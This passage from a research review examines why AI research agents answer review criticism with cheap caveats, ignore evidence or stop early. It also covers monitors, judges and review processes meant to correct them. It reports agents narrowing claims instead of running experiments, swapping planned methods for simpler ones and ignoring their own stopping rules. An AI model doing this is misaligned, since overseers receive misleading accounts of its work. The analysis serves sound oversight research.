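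Agents may also add caveats because that is the easiest way to make a criticised claim true, though none of these studies tested this hypothesis. Changing "internal signals don't work" to "these six signals didn't work" takes seconds and can't fail, while a new experiment takes hours and may produce another bad result.

Some behaviour elsewhere fits this hypothesis. In Trehan and Chopra's project, the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one when a training run had completed only 1% of its steps. Agents in *Into the Unknown* reported shortfalls they had noticed themselves instead of fixing them. But the Personas agent spent nine hours testing a new method near the end of its run, so effort can't explain everything.

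These explanations predict different responses to the same review.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of creativity | The agent changes its approach if someone suggests another | Add two workable approaches to the review |
| Poor judgment | The agent responds better if it knows which finding is fatal | Mark the fatal finding and explain why rewording can't fix it |
| Fixation on an early belief | A new session changes course where the original does not | Give the draft, files and review to a new session as another agent's work |
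| Short-sightedness | The agent attempts more if it first has to plan its remaining time | Require a plan with costs before any edit |
| Compulsory paper | The agent reports failure if it is allowed to | Accept "no publishable result" as an outcome |
| Lost instructions | Caveats become more common after compaction | Restore the full review and rules after each compaction |
| Cheapest edit | The agent runs the missing experiment if it costs almost nothing | Supply working code and data for that experiment |

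A tester can again copy a run just before the review arrives, this time changing one thing in each copy. Some changes will affect more than one cause. Starting a new session, for example, removes both the agent's attachment to the draft and the clutter in its context. Giving another new session the whole log would help separate the two effects.

With 20 copies per condition, a rise in changes of direction from 10% to 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 26 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large effect, but the copies should come from several projects, since one project may be unusually hard to rescue. Several of the explanations could be right at once. For short questions with known answers, Jiang and colleagues found little support for two other causes, familiarity with the subject and the complexity of the problem.

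### Agents that ignore evidence

We would expect an agent fixated on a belief to also resist evidence from its own experiments. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, 2026) looked for this resistance in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains.

Some of the tasks required only a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. In others, the agent had to find a hidden answer by testing hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, with each model run in two simple scaffolds.

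The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in more than 600 logs as hypotheses, tests, evidence or judgments, and link related steps. Experts who checked 25 of the logs agreed with about 96% of the labels. The agent left at least one piece of evidence unused in 68% of the logs and never revised a hypothesis in 71%. It revised a hypothesis because of evidence against it in only 26%.

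The 26% is a share of all logs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* instead presents it as the rate at which agents used contradictory evidence to change their output. The results for each model give a better idea of what happened after a contradiction.

| Share of logs in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
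|---|---|---|---|
| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |

At most 41 + 23 = 64% of Claude's logs contain a refutation of either kind, so Claude revised a hypothesis in at least 41/64, or 64%, of the logs where it faced one. The same calculation gives at least 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-OSS-120B. These limits are rough, and an agent that revised once may have ignored other contradictions in the same log. Still, the agents changed their minds after a refutation more often than you would guess from the 26%.

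The 68% figure for unused evidence probably overstates the problem too. Under the labelling rules, every tool output counted as evidence, which would include a message that a file had been copied. Agents also left evidence unused more often in procedural tasks (82%) than in tasks that required hypotheses (60%), where using it matters more.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't repair these faults and that developers need to train models to reason scientifically. In their analysis of task success, the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation and the model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. But their two scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent expressed its actions, and the labelled logs all came from one of them. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether an outside reviewer or a rule for restarting would help.

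The other experiment is more discouraging about fixing a run early. Agents received the opening steps of a successful run and continued from there. One or two steps improved results in the procedural tasks, but in the tasks that required hypotheses or a long search, agents improved only when they received almost the whole run.

All three models are old, and newer ones can revise their beliefs correctly when the problem is well defined. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models calculate exactly how new evidence should change a probability and stay consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. A simple inability to revise beliefs is therefore an unlikely cause of the caveats.

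Agents can still let prior knowledge override the evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy on tasks with biological data, but only 41% on a stricter measure of whether their answers depended on the data supplied. They often kept their answer after the researchers changed the evidence. When the researchers hid the gene names, the agents responded more to reversed evidence. They could evidently analyse the data, but sometimes relied on what they already knew about the genes instead.

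A belief learned in training differs from one formed on the first day of a run, so this doesn't prove that fixation caused the caveats. But the method would work for research agents. A tester can leave the evidence as it is, remove whatever supports the old belief, and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Remedies that people have tried

Giving the agents more time to reason improved their papers but not their response to criticism. Kirgis and colleagues first did two trial runs with Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning. The agents skimmed the literature and handed in almost unreadable papers within a few days. With extra-high reasoning, they read more widely and wrote better, but still settled on an approach too early and never started over. Runs at the highest setting often timed out. No expert graded the trial papers, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

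After the trial runs, the team also added a rule that the agent could not start writing until it had explored for 48 hours. A subagent could waive the rule if it judged that the agent had explored enough. Both agents still committed too early, and the Personas agent explored for only five hours. A rule without this exception might have worked better, but an agent could spend the 48 hours confirming its first idea. Requiring a minimum number of different approaches would make that harder.

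The team then asked Claude Fable 5 to repair the scaffold, using the results of the trial runs, a full log and the scaffold's documentation. The model gave too much weight to a single example, made sweeping changes and swapped one rule for another, without fixing the main problems. This was only one attempt, but it is a reason to have a person check any changes an agent proposes to its own review process.

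Trehan and Chopra's revision agent could revise either the idea or only the hypotheses after a failed experiment. It seldom ran, so there is no evidence on whether it chose well.

Their project also had the opposite problem from the shadow evaluations. Each idea initially had one hypothesis, so a minor coding error could make the system revise the whole idea. They then gave each idea a set of hypotheses, so one could fail without the others. They did not test this change separately, and three of their four projects still failed.

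A more promising remedy is to stop letting the agent decide when to finish. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes a monitor that starts the agent and watches its work. The agent can't end the run by writing a final report. When it completes an evaluation or stops, the monitor sends a summary of the evidence to a judge, which is another session of the same model. Depending on the judge's decision, the monitor stays silent, sends a correction or reopens the run.

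The test used a model of how much land burns in different parts of the world. The agent had to improve the model's formula. The overall score was an average over all regions, so it could hide a serious failure in one of them.

| Candidate formula | Overall score | Change in boreal forest score | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Reject |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accept |

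The difference in overall score was within the noise, but the aggressive formula badly damaged the predictions for boreal forests.

The monitor also kept agents working. In one run, it made the agent try combinations it had skipped, although the agent kept the original formula. In another, it did not let the agent stop at a candidate whose improvement was within the noise.

For comparison, Srinivasan and Paragiri ran the agent with a demanding prompt and no monitor, then added a paragraph to the prompt encouraging it to borrow ideas from other fields. The added paragraph led the agent to combine ideas sooner, but it still stopped after one shallow pass, and its best results were no better. This suggests that outside control can do something a better prompt can't. But the clearest evidence comes from one run, and one of the strongest candidates came from a run without the monitor.

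Reopening a run doesn't give the agent a better idea. The Codex rerun of the TabPFN question also sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped early, and the resulting paper had much the same faults. In *SailSearch*, a person challenged the agent's decision to give up and took the evidence to a second model, the "ideator", which proposed six new approaches. The first agent developed one of them into part of the final result.

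When that agent again recommended giving up after small tests, the ideator asked it to distinguish the configurations it had tested from the wider class it was drawing conclusions about. The TabPFN agent never made this distinction. *SailSearch* describes selected episodes from one project, so readers can't separate the ideator's contribution from the person's.

*When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study on chip-design software, describes a blunter method. The researchers set a demanding goal and sent inadequate results back for more work. They told some agents that the approaches already explored could not reach the goal, which forced the agents to look for others. This claim may be untrue, in which case the agent would abandon an approach that needed only a better experiment.

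These remedies probably have limits. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of long research runs, concludes that scaffolds mainly help agents use their existing abilities more reliably. For instance, the separate reviser that Chen and colleagues tested reduced damage to reports but didn't have to find a new approach.

### Proposals that still need a trial

Several other changes make sense given how the runs failed, but there are no controlled trials of whether they lead agents to revise more.

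The first change is to get criticism before the main experiments, when the plan is still easy to revise. Fujimura's critic did this in October 2026 and improved some comparisons, but there were no control runs and no agent changed its question. The plan also has to take early advice into account. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, experts had raised concerns about the amount of computing required, but the plans never addressed them, and the system recommended an experiment that could not finish within its limit of six hours on one GPU.

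An agent could also write down in advance which result would make it drop a claim. The TabPFN agent, for example, could have required its alarm to score at least 0.70 on real changes in the data. The alarm scored 0.60, so the agent would have had to withdraw or improve it. Someone other than the agent must enforce the rule, because the agent in Fujimura's run 018 ignored its own rule until the reviewer noticed.

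The rule should also specify how much a failure rules out, such as one internal signal or all of them.

Some evidence suggests that agents will keep such records if a scaffold requires them to. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents with an ordinary planning method went from hypothesis to test to evidence but never explicitly revised a belief. Agents with a protocol that tracked each hypothesis and their confidence in it also revised their beliefs explicitly, and tied every change to a specific piece of evidence. The protocol makes the agents' decisions easier to check, but this finding doesn't show that it makes those decisions better.

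Another proposal is to give the question to a new subagent that has no information about the failed approach. The research system in *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) already starts a new agent for each piece of work, but the project's files carry over, so the new agent can still take an old assumption from them.

A subagent that doesn't know which approaches have failed may propose one of them again, particularly if it runs the same model as the agent that tried them. One solution is to let the subagent write its plan first, then have another agent that knows the earlier attempts reject the plan if it repeats one.

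Finally, agents could be allowed to report "no publishable result". This would remove the pressure to turn every failure into a paper, but it would also make it easier for them to give up early, and the agents in the shadow evaluations already stopped with money and time left. The report should therefore list what the agent tried and what it could still try with the money and time left, and an outside judge should approve it.

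### A record of failed attempts

A record of failures can keep an agent from repeating them and provide material for a new attempt. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026, when the problem was still open. The hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line.

The blog post *The Life of a Negative Result* says that the system disproved all 650 of its first conjectures. According to the post, the system then recorded why each of 106 candidates had failed and what would justify trying it again, and used this record to plan the second round. Anthropic's own documents support only part of this account.

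Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) confirms that an unreleased Claude model tried 650 ideas and that none worked. The appendix to *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple and on the critical line* (2026) explains that every idea went through adversarial review. The 106 ideas that survived this review were consistent fragments, but none was even a partial proof.

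In Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account that Claude wrote from its logs, the model coordinating the second session read a list that briefly stated what was left of each idea from the first session. It found only known theorems, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, numerical checks and near-tautologies. From then on, it used the list only to tell subagents what not to repeat. Nothing in the final arguments came from the first session's output.

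The first session still shows that AI systems can abandon many failed ideas after criticism from other AI agents. But its conditions were very different from those of the shadow evaluations. The ideas took little work to produce, each had to pass a test, and the system lost little by discarding one. Neither agent in the shadow evaluations could discard its approach so easily once it had built a paper around it.

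A failure from the second session was more useful than the list. One subagent tried to construct a mathematical object that had to be positive everywhere, but found that the natural candidate took both positive and negative values. The coordinator did nothing with this finding for twelve hours. When the person running the session asked for more ideas, the coordinator gave the finding to a new subagent as a possible tool.

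The new subagent proved that the approach in its instructions could not work. It then counted the positive part instead of the negative part and obtained a result about the share of zeros on the line. Another subagent improved on this, and the proven minimum rose from 41.6% to 67.2%. This change of direction started from a precise description of what had failed, which a subagent that knew nothing of the earlier attempt would not have had.

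Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, mostly sent messages such as "keep going". His encouragement may have been enough to reopen the search, but there was no run without it for comparison. This persistence also wasted effort, since 30 of the roughly 60 subagents tried to make progress and contributed nothing to the result.

Other systems keep records closer to the one in the blog post. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for mathematical research, a curator agent records each failed approach, exactly where it failed, and under what conditions a variant might still work. Agents in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) must check a shared record before choosing a problem and update the record afterwards.

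A record of a failed test should also include how the test was run, because the idea may not have caused the failure. *The Life of a Negative Result* describes runs by the company Prime Intellect in which agents tried to train a small model in fewer steps. Grok 4.5 rejected the same change twice because of its own coding error. After other parts of its method had changed, Opus 5 retested a setting that had failed earlier and got its best result up to that point.

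### Setting up a review process

The steps below follow the order of a run. Most of the evidence comes from single projects, so it is worth trying the process on a few short studies before relying on it.

1. Define the possible outcomes. Allow the agent to report "no publishable result", but require a list of what it tried and approval from outside. There is no trial of this step.

2. Get criticism of the question and the plan before the main experiments. Check that the new plan answers each serious point. Fujimura's runs provide some evidence that this improves comparisons, but not that it makes agents choose better questions.

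3. Write down what would make the agent drop each main claim, and store these rules where compaction can't remove them. In one run, a reviewer used such a rule to get an unsupported claim withdrawn. No study has compared runs with and without the rules.

4. Record every failed approach with its settings, the reason it failed and what the failure does not rule out. Several research systems do this, and one failure led to a new mathematical result. There is no controlled evidence that the record itself helps.

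5. Reserve enough time and money for a second approach, at least as much as the first one cost. This is simple arithmetic, but the GPT-5.6 Sol agent in the shadow evaluations had almost nothing left by the time it had a draft.

6. Have a reviewer check the draft against the code and log, and put any fatal finding first. There is good evidence that detailed instructions help reviewers find more errors. Whether a clear ranking makes agents revise more is untested.

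7. For each fatal finding, require new evidence, a withdrawn claim or a new approach. Accept a caveat only if the narrower claim still answers the original question. This is a direct test of the cheapest-edit hypothesis, and nobody has reported a trial.

8. If the finding concerns the approach itself, ask two fresh subagents for new plans. Give one the record of failures and the other only the question and the data. The Riemann work is a single example in favour of passing on the failures, while the version without them is untested.

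9. Let an outside process decide when the run is over. Srinivasan and Paragiri's monitor and *SailSearch* both provide evidence that this can restart a search that an agent has given up, but from very few cases. Set a spending limit as well, because some questions have no answer that the agent can find.

10. Check the final version against the original findings, using a reviewer who has not seen the agent's replies. This won't make the agent revise more, but without it, the resolution rate is unknown.
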